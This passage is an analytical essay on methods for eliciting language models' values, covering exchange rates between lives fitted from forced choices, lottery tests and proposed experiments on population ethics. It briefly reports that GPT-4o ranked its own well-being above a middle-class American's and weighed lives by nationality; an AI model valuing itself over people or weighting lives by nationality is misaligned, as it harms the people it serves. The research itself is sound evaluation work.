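When the slopes differ, there is no single exchange rate between X and Y. For example, if X has a slope of 0.5, Y has a slope of 0.4, and X's intercept is 0.92 higher, then one X matches 10 Y, but 100 X match about 3,160 Y (32 for each X) and 1,000 X match about 56,000 Y (56 for each X). Calculating how much X matches a single Y gives a rate of 6.3 Y for each X. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into reciprocal rates, so that ten Y for one X implies a tenth of an X for one Y. This can hide a rate that changes with the quantities.

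The results that drew the most attention came from GPT-4o, which on these curves would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and which ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These are first findings, and OpenAI has long since replaced the model. The ten-to-one ratio is also less certain than the order of the two countries at equal numbers of lives, because only the ratio depends on the slope of the curves.

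### What newer models show

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models from 2025 and 2026, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Their outcomes include "60 giant pandas are saved from dying" and saving 1,000 people of a given nationality from terminal illness. For every model and every species, country and religion, they computed the Spearman correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility. This correlation equals 1 when both put the outcomes in the same order. It averaged 0.9998, and the lowest average for any model in any of the three domains was 0.9979. So these models almost always rank saving more of the same group above saving fewer.

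Zhou and Ackerman do not fit logarithmic curves, but they list the highest and lowest utilities in each domain, which is enough to estimate rough slopes. For DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Christian has a utility of −2.57 and saving 1,000 has a utility of 2.49. Dividing the difference by ln 1,000 gives a slope of 0.73. If the slope for Hindus is equally steep, even the gap of 0.30 between saving one Christian and saving one Hindu implies a rate of only about 1.5. For MiMo V2.5 Pro, a model from Xiaomi, saving one human has a utility of 2.17 in the animal domain and saving 60 has a utility of 2.69, which gives a slope of 0.13.

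The low slope doesn't mean MiMo is indifferent to the number of humans, because Zhou and Ackerman fitted each domain separately. In the religion domain, the outcomes differ mainly in the number of people, so number accounts for most of the range of utilities. In the animal domain, most of the range comes from differences between species. MiMo and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus both rank saving one human above saving 60 of any other species on the list. A slope is therefore only meaningful relative to other utilities from the same fit, and it can't be meaningfully combined with an intercept gap from another fit.

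A logarithmic curve can mislead, as it does for cockroaches in Qwen3.6 Plus's ranking. Saving 1, 2 and 60 cockroaches has utilities of −2.49, −2.13 and −1.94. On a logarithmic curve, the step from 2 to 60 would be nearly five times as large as the step from 1 to 2. In the ranking, it is about half as large. Yet the best-fitting logarithmic curve has a mean squared error of only 0.014, well within the cut-off that Mazeika and colleagues use. On that curve, it takes about 10^18 cockroaches to match one human. On a curve drawn through the last two points alone, it takes more than 10^33. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the 60 cockroaches in the ranking, so neither reflects a choice the model made.

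These slopes are also rough because Zhou and Ackerman elicited the choices at temperature 0. Almost every pair therefore comes out as unanimous or as a tie between the two orders of presentation, and such pairs give little information about the size of the gaps. The choices are strong evidence for the ranking but weak evidence for the shape of the curve.

Others have applied the exchange-rate method to newer models. The Center for AI Safety has a dashboard of exchange rates between companies and between countries that covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, by the blogger Arctotherium, uses a similar method to compare groups of people. Any exchange rate computed from such curves depends on the slope in the same way.

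### Why the bend is compatible with the total view

N and ln N rank sure outcomes of one kind in the same order. They differ only in the size of the gaps between outcomes, which the fit estimates from how consistently the model chooses. A logarithmic curve therefore does not by itself show that the model rejects the total view, on which saving 2,000 people is twice as good as saving 1,000.

Lives saved are also a poor test of population theories. The people in danger already exist, so a rescue raises welfare without changing the number of people who ever live, leaving aside any children they later have. The total, average, variable-value, critical-level and person-affecting views therefore all favour saving more people, as long as the extra years are good ones. The curve is thus no evidence for a variable-value view, even though it resembles one. On Hurka's view, added people count for less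 as the population grows, but a rescue adds nobody. His function also levels off, while ln N grows without limit.

The bend may come from how easily a model tells two numbers apart. Suppose a model always chooses the larger number, but registers each number with an error proportional to its size, so that it could take 100 for 50 or for 200. More exactly, it registers ln N plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The probability that it chooses N₁ over N₂ is then

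P(N₁ over N₂) = Φ((ln N₁ − ln N₂) / (s√2))

This is the Thurstonian formula with variances of 1 and utilities of (1/s) ln N. A model whose choices depended only on the number of lives would therefore produce a logarithmic curve, with a slope of 0.5 in ln N when s = 2. Gustav Fechner derived a logarithmic law of sensation from similar reasoning in the nineteenth century.

Current models are unlikely to mistake 1,000 for 2,000 when both appear as digits, but other proportional errors have the same effect. For example, a model might rank rescues by total benefit when the question leaves open how much each person gains. If its implicit estimate of the gain per person varies between questions, the total varies by the same factor. Comparisons between different groups will then follow the formula above, with s as the spread in the logarithm of that estimate. A noisy version of the total view would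 therefore produce a logarithmic curve.

### A lottery over lives

Lotteries can distinguish the two curves because choices between lotteries depend on the size of the differences in value. Suppose a model must choose between saving some number of people for certain and an even chance of saving either 1 person or 100. The sure equivalent is the certain number that the model ranks as equal to the gamble. If value rises in proportion to N, the gamble is worth the same as saving (1 + 100) / 2 people, so the sure equivalent is 50.5. If value rises with ln N, the gamble is worth half of ln 1 plus half of ln 100, which is ln 10, so the sure equivalent is 10. The slope and intercept cancel out, so the test doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities.

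Offering 20 lives for certain would already be informative. A model that maximised the expected logarithm would take the 20, and one that maximised the expected number of lives would take the gamble. Other curves fall in between:

| Value of saving N people | Sure equivalent of an even chance of 1 or 100 | Sure equivalent of an even chance of 0 or 100 |
|---|---|---|
| N | 50.5 | 50 |
| √N | 30.3 | 25 |
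| ln(N + 1) | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| ln N | 10 | none |

The last cell is empty because ln N has no value at N = 0. As N approaches 0, the logarithm falls without limit, so any chance of saving nobody outweighs everything else. A gamble with a 99.9% chance of saving a million people and a 0.1% chance of saving nobody would rank below saving one person for certain. No sensible person would choose that way, and most real rescues can fail completely. The curve also can't represent how much better it is to save one person than none. Using ln(N + 1) avoids the problem, but the 1 is arbitrary. With ln(N + 100), the sure equivalent of the first gamble jumps to 42.

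A sure equivalent near 50 would be more informative than one near 10. It would count against the logarithm as a measure of value, unless the model were risk-seeking by just enough to offset diminishing value. A sure equivalent near 10 could reflect either diminishing value or risk aversion.

Mazeika and colleagues used only sure outcomes in their exchange-rate experiments. The closest evidence on lotteries concerns small sums of money and comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026). Marks and Vollberg asked nine chat models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. They also had the models choose between sure amounts and gambles with even odds over the same sums. They described the ratings with a power curve, in which the rating rises with the amount raised to an exponent. The curve is a straight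 line if the exponent is 1 and flattens as the amount grows if the exponent is lower.

When each sum came in a separate prompt, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. At 0.2, a win of £12 counts as only 2.3 times as good as a win of £0.20, though it is sixty times as large. Marks and Vollberg then gave two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, all the sums in one list, and the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. When the sums came in separate prompts but the model could see its earlier ratings, the exponents were between about 0.34 and 0.56. A second experiment on stock prices showed the same pattern, so the low exponents were largely due to how the question was asked.

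The choices showed little bend even with separate prompts. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. If the same holds for lives, the sure equivalent of the gamble between 1 and 100 will be much closer to 50 than to 10. Whether it holds is quite uncertain, because caution makes little sense with £12 at stake and may make more sense with lives. The other four models followed expected value less closely. GPT-4o mini took the gamble on 54% of the trials where the gamble had the lower expected value, so its sure equivalent would mean very little. Most of the models also preferred the sure amount when the expected values were equal, which is a reason to test several sure numbers of lives and not just one near 50.

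### Insensitivity to numbers in people and models

Psychologists use the term scope insensitivity for responses that barely change with the amount at stake. When the responses are to suffering, a version of this is psychophysical numbing, in which people grow more indifferent as the number of victims rises. Robert Jay Lifton introduced the term and Paul Slovic developed it in work on genocide. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a study of charts and emotion, gives the example that people feel about as much empathy for 200,000 lives lost as for 300,000.

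*Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) reports a similar pattern outside the laboratory. As daily cases and deaths rose, tweets expressed less anger, anxiety and other emotion, and English-language tweets became more analytical. This is consistent with numbing, but it is a correlation over time, and people may have become used to the pandemic.

A logarithmic curve looks like numbing because going from 200,000 lives to 300,000 adds 0.41a, less than the 0.69a added by going from one life to two. But a person who feels almost the same about the two larger numbers would still save the 300,000 if given the choice, because the difference is obvious when the numbers are side by side. Marks and Vollberg note that people, like their models, respond more linearly when they judge options together.

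*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which acting saves some people and sacrifices others, with ratios of saved to sacrificed from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemmas were presented as text, most models became more willing to act as the ratio improved, along an S-shaped curve. LLaMA-3.2-90B, a Meta model from 2024, chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 when ten people would die to save one, and about 0.6 when one would die to save ten. Since it still declined about 40% of the time at the best ratio, something besides the numbers affected its choices, perhaps a reluctance to sacrifice anyone.

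When the same dilemmas appeared as images, the curves often flattened. A written caption with more context had little effect, so the extra detail alone doesn't explain the change. The models may have misjudged how many people the picture showed, or estimated the number correctly but given it less weight. The flat curve is consistent with both explanations, but asking each model to count the people first would help distinguish them.

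The dilemmas and the forced choices both show the model two numbers at once, which makes responding to scale easiest. An agent that drafts one line of a health budget may see only one number. A better test for that situation would be to ask a model, in separate conversations, how much a government should spend to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 people, and then compare the answers. Marks and Vollberg obtained flat ratings from separate prompts, so there is reason to expect the amounts to rise far more slowly than the number of lives, even in a model that always picks the larger rescue when it sees both numbers.

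## Which choices tell the population theories apart

A model that ranks saving 1,000 people above saving 100 could be following almost any population axiology, because the people in danger already exist. Choices that change how many people ever live distinguish the theories better. For example, the total and variable-value views rank 10,000 people at welfare 50 above 1,000 at the same welfare, as does the critical-level view if its level is below 50. The average view ranks the two populations equally, so this choice separates it from those three views, but it doesn't separate the three, out of five main views, from one another.

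The theories give different answers when a question offers a choice between a larger population and a better-off one. The choice must also determine whether some people ever exist, because person-affecting views treat those people differently from everyone else. The question should state who, if anyone, lives in both futures.

### The size exponent

Suppose a researcher describes populations in which everyone has the same welfare. The sizes run from 100 to a million in steps of ten, and the welfare levels are 1, 5, 20 and 80. These 20 populations make 190 pairs. In 60 of the pairs one population is larger and the other is happier, so the model has to trade one against the other. The researcher fits utilities to the choices and finds that they follow a curve with one logarithm for size and another for welfare:

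U = A ln N + B ln w

The slopes A and B describe how steeply utility rises with size and with welfare. Dividing by B, which is positive if the model likes welfare at all, leaves the order of the populations unchanged:

U / B = (A/B) ln N + ln w = ln(N^g × w), where g = A/B

A logarithm preserves order too, so the model ranks these populations by N^g × w, where g is the size exponent. When g is 1, the ranking matches the total view, and when g is 0, it matches the average view. When g is between 0 and 1, each extra life adds less as the population grows.

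The exponent g is easier to trust than either slope. Halving the sampling temperature would roughly double both slopes but leave their ratio unchanged. If a model ranked populations by total welfare with some proportional error, the error would affect both curves equally, and g would still be 1.

Two populations tie when N₂ = N₁ × (w₁/w₂)^(1/g). For 1,000 people at welfare 80 against a population at welfare 1, this gives 1,000 × 80^(1/g):

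| Size exponent g | People at welfare 1 who match 1,000 people at welfare 80 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 million |
| 0.25 | about 41 billion |
| 0.1 | about 10^22 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

A single choice places the exponent g above or below a cut-off of ln(w₁/w₂) / ln(N₂/N₁). A model that picks 1,000 people at 80 over 100,000 at 1 has an exponent below 0.95, which barely narrows the range. Welfare levels of 80 and 40 work better. The cut-off is 1 if the population at 40 is twice as large, 0.5 if it is 4 times as large, 0.25 at 16 times and 0.1 at 1,024 times. Lives at both levels are clearly good, so the answers don't depend on how the model interprets a life barely worth living.

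Every g above 0 implies the repugnant conclusion. However small g is, and however close to zero the lower welfare level is, a finite number of people at that level match the value of the happy population, and adding one more makes the larger population rank higher. Avoiding the conclusion requires a size factor with an upper limit, such as N / (1 + N/10,000), which is close to N for small populations and never reaches 10,000. With this factor, 1,000 people at welfare 80 have a value of about 72,700, while any number of people at welfare 1 have a value below 10,000.

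A bounded size factor has no single exponent. With this one, g is 0.74 between 1,000 and 10,000 people but only 0.04 between 100,000 and a million, so a researcher should estimate g separately in several ranges of size. Even then, no finite set of questions can prove that a ranking implies the repugnant conclusion, because the size factor might level off beyond the largest population tested.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on how people in the United States rank populations. In one of them, 461 participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people with a larger one that was less happy or less unhappy, with happiness measured on a scale from −100 to +100. Half were told to answer quickly and half to reflect. The table gives the mean ratings for happy populations, where 4 means equally good and higher ratings mean the larger population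 is better. The cut-offs come from the formula above.

| Alternative to 1,000 people at 100 | Cut-off for g | Quick answer | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 0.02 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 0.08 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 0.15 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 0.10 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 0.05 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

With a single exponent, a billion people at 50 should be more attractive than 100,000 at 70, because the cut-off is lower, but participants rated the billion lower. A size factor that levels off would explain this, but so would a refusal to accept a large drop in welfare in exchange for any number of extra people. The ratings are also averages over participants who may hold quite different views. A language model's fitted exponent needs the same check against its choices, because a regression will return a value of g even if no single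 exponent describes them.

### Adding lives to a population

The critical-level view doesn't have a single exponent either, but its exponent varies with welfare instead of population size. With a critical level of 5, the exponent is 0.91 for comparisons between welfare 80 and welfare 40, 0.77 between 80 and 10, and 0.60 between 80 and 6. If the lower welfare is 5 or below, no number of people at that level is enough to match the population at 80.

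Adding people to an existing population is a more direct test. Suppose 1,000 people live at welfare 80, and the model can choose to add 100 more without affecting the original 1,000. The researcher varies the welfare of the added people to find the threshold above which the model adds them. The threshold is 0 on the total view, 5 on the critical-level view, and 80 on the average view. If the model ranks populations by N^g times average welfare, the threshold is roughly (1 − g) times the existing average, so a g of 0.5 gives about 40.

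Repeating the test with the existing people at 20 shows whether the threshold depends on their welfare. The critical level stays at 5, while the average view's threshold falls to 20 and the threshold for a g of 0.5 falls to about 10. The result also gives a second estimate of g. If it differs from the estimate from whole populations, N^g times average welfare is the wrong description of the model's ranking.

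To test for the sadistic conclusion, the researcher offers a choice between adding one person at −10 and adding ten people at +1. If the existing population is 1,000 people at 80, adding the one miserable life lowers the average to 79.9, while adding the ten slightly happy lives lowers it to 79.2. The average view therefore favours the miserable life, and so does the critical-level view if its level is above about 2.2. The total view favours the ten happy lives. The average view's ranking depends on the existing people's welfare. If they were at 1 instead of 80, adding ten more people at 1 would leave the average unchanged, so the average view would favour that over adding the miserable life.

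One might object that this choice varies the number of people added as well as whether their lives are good or bad. Sakamoto considers a similar objection and shows that the main theorems still hold if the two additions differ by at most one person. A matching test would offer a choice between adding ten people at −1 and adding eleven at +1. On the average view, adding the ten unhappy people is still better, since it gives an average of 79.20 rather than 79.14. On the critical-level view with a level of 5, adding the eleven happy people is now better, so the two versions together distinguish these views.

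### Lives not worth living

The logarithm of welfare is undefined at zero or below, so testing how a model ranks miserable lives requires separate questions. A ranking may treat these lives differently from happy ones. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a class of views in which each additional happy life adds less value than the one before, while every additional miserable life is equally bad. Such a ranking would have a low size exponent for happy populations and an exponent of 1 for unhappy ones.

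Caviola and colleagues tested this by asking 789 people to compare civilisations that differed only in size. A rating of 4 means no preference, and a higher number favours the larger civilisation:

| Lives | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

The preference for more happy people weakened and then reversed, while the preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that this asymmetry would probably be at least as strong for astronomically large populations, which would make preventing vast suffering a higher priority than creating vast happiness.

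The ratings for neutral lives weaken that argument. They fall in the same way as the others, so part of the trend has nothing to do with welfare. Subtracting them, which is only roughly valid for rating points, leaves a preference for more happy people of 0.47, 0.35 and 0.23, and a preference for fewer unhappy people of 1.61, 1.42 and 1.16. Unhappiness still has a much larger effect, but that effect no longer grows with size. A test of a language model needs the same control, because a model may prefer big or small civilisations regardless of welfare.

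Testing the procreation asymmetry requires a different comparison, between adding one happy person, adding one unhappy person and adding nobody. Caviola and colleagues asked people to imagine a world of a million neutral lives. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint, adding a person at +100 scored 5.06 and adding one at −100 scored 3.08, so people judged adding the happy person to be about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad. In a later experiment, both effects were stronger in an empty world than in a world of 10 billion people. Fewer than 2% of participants said the questions made no sense or they didn't know the answer.

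These results count against the asymmetry, but they don't distinguish the total view from the average view, because adding a person at +100 to a neutral world raises both its total and its average. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the study for The Unjournal, has only weak confidence in the finding because he expects such answers to depend on which other populations are available. For example, someone might favor adding a happy person when the alternative is adding nobody, but not when the alternative is a better life for someone who already exists.

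A miserable world separates the total and average views more sharply. Suppose 1,000 people live at −100, and another 1,000 could join them at −80. Adding them would raise the average from −100 to −90 but lower total welfare from −100,000 to −180,000. Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world when this raised the average, even though doing so seems obviously worse. A model that does the same has therefore not necessarily misread the question.

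### Saving, creating and sharing

A direct test of person-affecting views is a choice between helping existing people and creating new ones. Suppose 900 people will have a lifetime welfare of 80 whatever happens. Another 100 are ill, and will have a lifetime welfare of 80 if treated and 40 if they die now. Instead of treating them, a government could create 100 new people, each with a lifetime welfare of 60.

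Treatment gives a total welfare of 80,000 and an average of 80, while creating the new people gives a total of 82,000 and an average of 74.5. The total view and the critical-level view with a level of 5 therefore favour creating them, while the average and person-affecting views favour treatment. If the new people each had a welfare of 40, the total view would rank the two options equally. A consistent preference for treatment in that case would show that a model gives less weight to welfare from creating people than to the same amount given to existing people.

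The question should be which outcome is better, not what the government ought to do. A model might rank the world with the new people as better and still answer that a government has a duty to treat the sick.

In the populations so far, everyone has had equal or nearly equal welfare. To test whether the distribution of welfare affects the model's choices, the researcher can offer a choice between 1,000 people at 50 and a population with 500 people at 80 and 500 at 20. Both have the same total welfare and number of people, so the total, average, variable-value and critical-level views rank them equally. A clear preference for the equal population would point to a prioritarian view, on which a gain matters more the worse off the person is, or an egalitarian view, on which inequality itself makes a population worse.

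Such a preference also changes the meaning of the size exponent g. Suppose a model ranks populations by adding up the square root of each person's welfare, which counts everyone in full. If all N people in a population have the same welfare w, the sum is N × √w. This gives the same order as N² × w, so the fitted g is 2. A fitted g of 1 looks like the total view, but in a model that values welfare by its square root, it means the model gives each life less weight as the population grows. The meaning of an exponent of 0 doesn't change.

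Comparing an unequal population with equal ones of the same size can measure the bend in how a model values welfare. If half the people are at 81 and half at 1, a model that adds up welfare will rank the population level with an equal one at 41, the average. A model that adds up the square roots of welfare will rank it level with an equal one at 25, because the average of 9 and 1 is 5, and 5 squared is 25. If the model values welfare as w^b, multiplying the fitted g by b gives the weight it puts on the number of people.

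The correction could be large if models resemble people. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked about 300 people in the UK to choose between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that left some people better off and others worse off. In choices that didn't involve death, where the possible gain and loss were each one step on a ladder of life situations, the median participant would accept the unequal policy only if at most about one person in five lost out. When participants gambled over their own life situation instead, the median participant would accept about a three in ten chance of losing out.

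### People whom the choice does not affect

If a question states only that everyone else is the same in both futures, the total and critical-level views can rank the two populations, but the average and variable-value views may not be able to. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, explain this difference using separability. An axiology is separable if adding the same unaffected group to both populations never changes which one is better. On the total view, the group adds the same amount to each population's total, so it cancels out.

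On the average view, the ranking of two populations can depend on people whose lives are the same either way. If nobody else exists, the average view favours 1,000 people at welfare 80 over 100,000 people at welfare 1, because their average is higher. If another million people live at welfare 0 in both futures, the average is about 0.080 with the small population and 0.091 with the large one, so the average view favours the large one.

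Tarsney and Thomas prove that this is part of a general pattern. When a population of n people with average welfare w joins a background of Z people with average welfare c, the overall average changes by

n(w − c) / (n + Z)

If the background population Z is huge, the denominator is almost the same for both options, so the comparison depends on n(w − c). This is the critical-level formula, so the average view behaves like a critical-level view whose level is c, the average welfare of the background population. For the choice between 1,000 people at welfare 80 and 100,000 at welfare 1, with a background at welfare 0, the two views agree once the background exceeds 395,000 people.

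Variable-value views converge in the same way, but Tarsney and Thomas can't give a general threshold for them, because the size factor can grow almost in proportion to the population up to any size before it levels off.

Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that the usual definition of the repugnant conclusion excludes, for no good reason, cases where some people are unaffected by the choice. In one of their examples, ten people have wellbeing −10 whichever option is chosen, and the options are to add ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth. The average view ranks adding the 10,000 higher because they bring the average closer to zero, while the total view ranks adding the ten higher. Spears and Budolfson prove that every plausible ordering implies the repugnant conclusion in some such case, and conclude that avoiding it can't be a reason to prefer one ordering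 over another.

The choice between a small, happy population and a large, less happy one can still help identify a model's ranking if the question states the background. Otherwise, a model might choose the large population because it follows the total view, or because it follows the average view and includes the rest of the world in the average.

The rest of the world is very large if it includes the past. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate, on cautious assumptions, that about 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. They think the average welfare of such a population could well be close to zero, though any estimate is speculative. If it is, the average view would agree closely with the total view about most real choices.

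Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the effect with a choice between making 10 billion people somewhat happier (from welfare 1 to 1.5) and ensuring that 10^17 future people exist at welfare 2. With no background population, the average view values adding the future people about twice as much as the improvement. With a background population of 10^20 people at welfare 0, it values adding them about 40 million times as much. One could avoid this by counting only people whom our actions might still affect. They object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that it can lead two people with the same values to work against each other.

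The simplest wording for a test is that no other people or animals ever live. The researcher can then repeat the question with a million people at 0 added to both sides, and again with a million people at 80. Under the average view, the large population becomes the better choice in the first case but not in the second. If a model's answer switches in both, the switch is probably due to the presence of the extra sentence rather than its content.

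### Describing welfare and fixing zero

All these tests assume that the model interprets a welfare of 1 or 80 as the researcher intends. Sakamoto describes level 1 as "barely surviving in poverty", which many readers would place below zero. Caviola and colleagues define the scale by how people feel. Someone at 0 feels neither good nor bad, someone at +1 feels only slightly better, and +100 and −100 are the best bliss and the worst suffering imaginable.

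In the experiment with the civilisation of 1,000 people, 159 of 622 participants gave the wrong answer when asked how someone at level 0 would feel. Of these, 96 thought the person would be extremely unhappy, perhaps because 0 is the lowest score on most scales. Caviola and colleagues excluded everyone who answered wrongly, but including them did not change the pattern of results. A language model should also have to answer this question correctly before its choices are counted.

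A model may interpret 0 correctly and still treat suffering as more intense than happiness assigned the same number. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues compared happiness like falling in love with suffering like being tortured. On average, participants said about 76% of a population had to be happy for its existence to be good. When both experiences were mild, and the instructions stated that an hour of one exactly cancelled an hour of the other, the average fell to about 62%, and 37% of participants said that 50% or 51% was enough. So the wording probably accounted for part of the apparent asymmetry between happiness and suffering.

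A description should also address side effects such as crowding. Caviola and colleagues told participants that the civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources or overpopulation, and later asked whether they had assumed this. Some participants still worried about crowding. The instructions left open whether other human populations existed, which matters for the average view. A level of happiness describes how someone feels at a given time, so the question also has to state that all the lives are equally long or give each person's lifetime welfare.

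Numbers make the choices precise but can also influence the answer. When Caviola and colleagues showed participants populations of 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40, only 47% could tell that the totals were equal. A language model can multiply easily, and giving it two numbers per population may prompt it to do so. An exponent of 1 would then reflect the model's habit of multiplying rather than how it values populations.

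Describing lives in words avoids this. Cooper and colleagues wrote five short portraits of a person's job, relationships and physical fitness. The portraits range from someone who loves all three to someone who is lonely, short of money and too ill to work. Participants rated on a scale from 0 to 10 how satisfied each person would be, and the median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. A researcher could use portraits like these instead of numbers and ask the model to rate them separately.

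Ratings give the order of the portraits but not reliable distances between them. Cooper and colleagues measured the distances by asking participants to choose between a guaranteed life and a gamble between the lives just above and below it. Most participants needed better than even odds of getting the better life to accept the gamble, so on average a step near the bottom of the scale mattered more than a step near the top.

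However, the gambles don't show which level of welfare is neutral. Cooper and colleagues set the utility of death at 0 and ranked it below all five lives, so no life in their study could be worse than death. Dying also differs from never having existed. A rating of 0 for life satisfaction means "not at all satisfied", which may be well below neutral.

A safer way is to keep the person fixed and ask the model whether an extra year like the one in the portrait would be better for them than an extra year of dreamless sleep. If the model is indifferent between the two, the portrait marks zero. Because the same person exists in both cases, the answer doesn't presuppose any view about creating people.

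### The verdicts

In the table, the critical level is 5 and the variable-value view uses the size factor N / (1 + N/10,000). Only the people mentioned in a test exist, and alternative or added populations consist of different people. For the person-affecting view, "tie" includes versions on which the populations can't be compared, and the verdict in brackets applies if the view includes the procreation asymmetry.

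| Test | Total | Average | Variable-value | Critical-level | Person-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 80, or 100,000 at 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | tie |
| The same, with a million others at 0 on both sides | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | tie |
| 1,000 people at 50, or 10,000 at 50 | 10,000 | tie | 10,000 | 10,000 | tie |
| 1,000 people at 80: add 100 at 1, or nobody | add | nobody | nobody | nobody | tie |
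| 1,000 people at 80: add one at −10, or ten at +1 | ten | one | one | one | tie (ten) |
| 1,000 people at −100: add 1,000 at −80, or nobody | nobody | add | nobody | nobody | tie (nobody) |
| Treat 100 existing people, or create 100 at 60 | create | treat | create | create | treat |
| 1,000 people at 50, or 500 at 80 and 500 at 20 | tie | tie | tie | tie | tie |

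## What models' choices show about welfare, distribution and new lives

No published study seems to have offered language models a choice between populations that differ in both size and welfare. Zhou and Ackerman used outcomes that differ in how many beings survive and what kind they are, but not in how well the survivors go on to live, and all of the beings already exist. There also seems to be no systematic test of whether models treat creating a happy person as an improvement. The size exponent of every current model is therefore unknown, and so is whether any model's choices imply the repugnant conclusion.

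Opper's *Should we choose World Z over World A?*, an informal poll on an AI company's website, is the closest thing to a direct test. World A has 10 billion people with extremely good lives, and World Z has 100 trillion people with lives barely worth living. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash voted to create World Z, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro voted against.

But the question opens with the words "To maximize the total sum of happiness in the universe", so it already specifies how to rank the outcomes, and the models only have to compare totals. A model that ranked populations by average welfare could still correctly answer yes. All five models that voted for World Z gave the stated goal as their reason, and Claude Opus 4.8 called World Z morally unattractive while voting for it. The models also responded to one another's arguments between rounds, so their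 six votes aren't independent.

The models were too certain even about the arithmetic. World Z has 10,000 times as many people as World A, so it has more total happiness only if its lives are more than one ten-thousandth as good. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly claimed that any positive value would be enough.

A researcher could easily repair the question by deleting the opening clause, setting the welfare levels at 80 and 1, and stating that nobody else ever lives. Choosing World Z would then indicate that a model's size exponent is above 0.48, and choosing World A would indicate that it is below.

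### Stated views

A model's stated view of a theory is a poor substitute for its choices. In another poll, Opper asked four models about negative utilitarianism, which puts reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 defended it as a way to set priorities, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected it because it seems to recommend the painless extinction of all sentient life. Someone who wants governments to deal with severe suffering first could hold almost any population axiology, so GPT-5.5's vote doesn't help predict which world it would choose when given no goal. It would be better to ask a model which theory it favours, then run the forced choices in separate conversations and check whether that theory predicts them.

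*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) measured stated views more carefully, though the 15 models it tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. It used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence, or helping whoever benefits most even when this requires personal sacrifice. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as letting innocent people die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. Each model rated every statement ten times under each of six versions of the instructions, giving 540 answers per model.

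A sample of ordinary people had averaged 3.65 for impartial beneficence and 3.31 for instrumental harm. Among models whose answers were consistent enough to interpret, 11 of 14 scored above the human average on beneficence, and 10 of 11 scored below it on harm. Marraffini and colleagues describe this as an artificial morality that matches no established theory, but the very high beneficence scores came mostly from small models, such as Google's Gemma 1.1 7B at 6.14. GPT-4 scored 3.64 on beneficence, almost the same as people, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 3.13.

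Neither half of the scale distinguishes between the population theories. The total and average views both count everyone impartially, so a high beneficence score fits either. The instrumental harm half is about which acts are permissible, and someone can rank a world with more survivors as better but still refuse to kill anyone to bring it about. The scale also has no statements about creating people.

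### Output against equality

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated the distribution of work by having 20 chat models assign questions one at a time to twelve recipients, in 63 sequences of 50 questions each. The recipients were smaller language models of very unequal ability, each with an anonymous code and an initial rating. If a recipient failed, the allocating model passed the question to another, up to a limit.

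Shi and colleagues treated the number of tasks a recipient received as its welfare, by analogy with job opportunities. They measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. If five recipients shared the tasks equally and the other seven got none, the score would be 5/12, or about 0.42. Output is the number of correct answers relative to their cost, which rises with their length. The table compares some of the models with three simple rules.

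| Allocator | Equality | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.9 |
| Rule: random | 0.817 | 33.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.9 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.415 | 44.3 |
| Rule: most productive so far | 0.250 | 122.2 |

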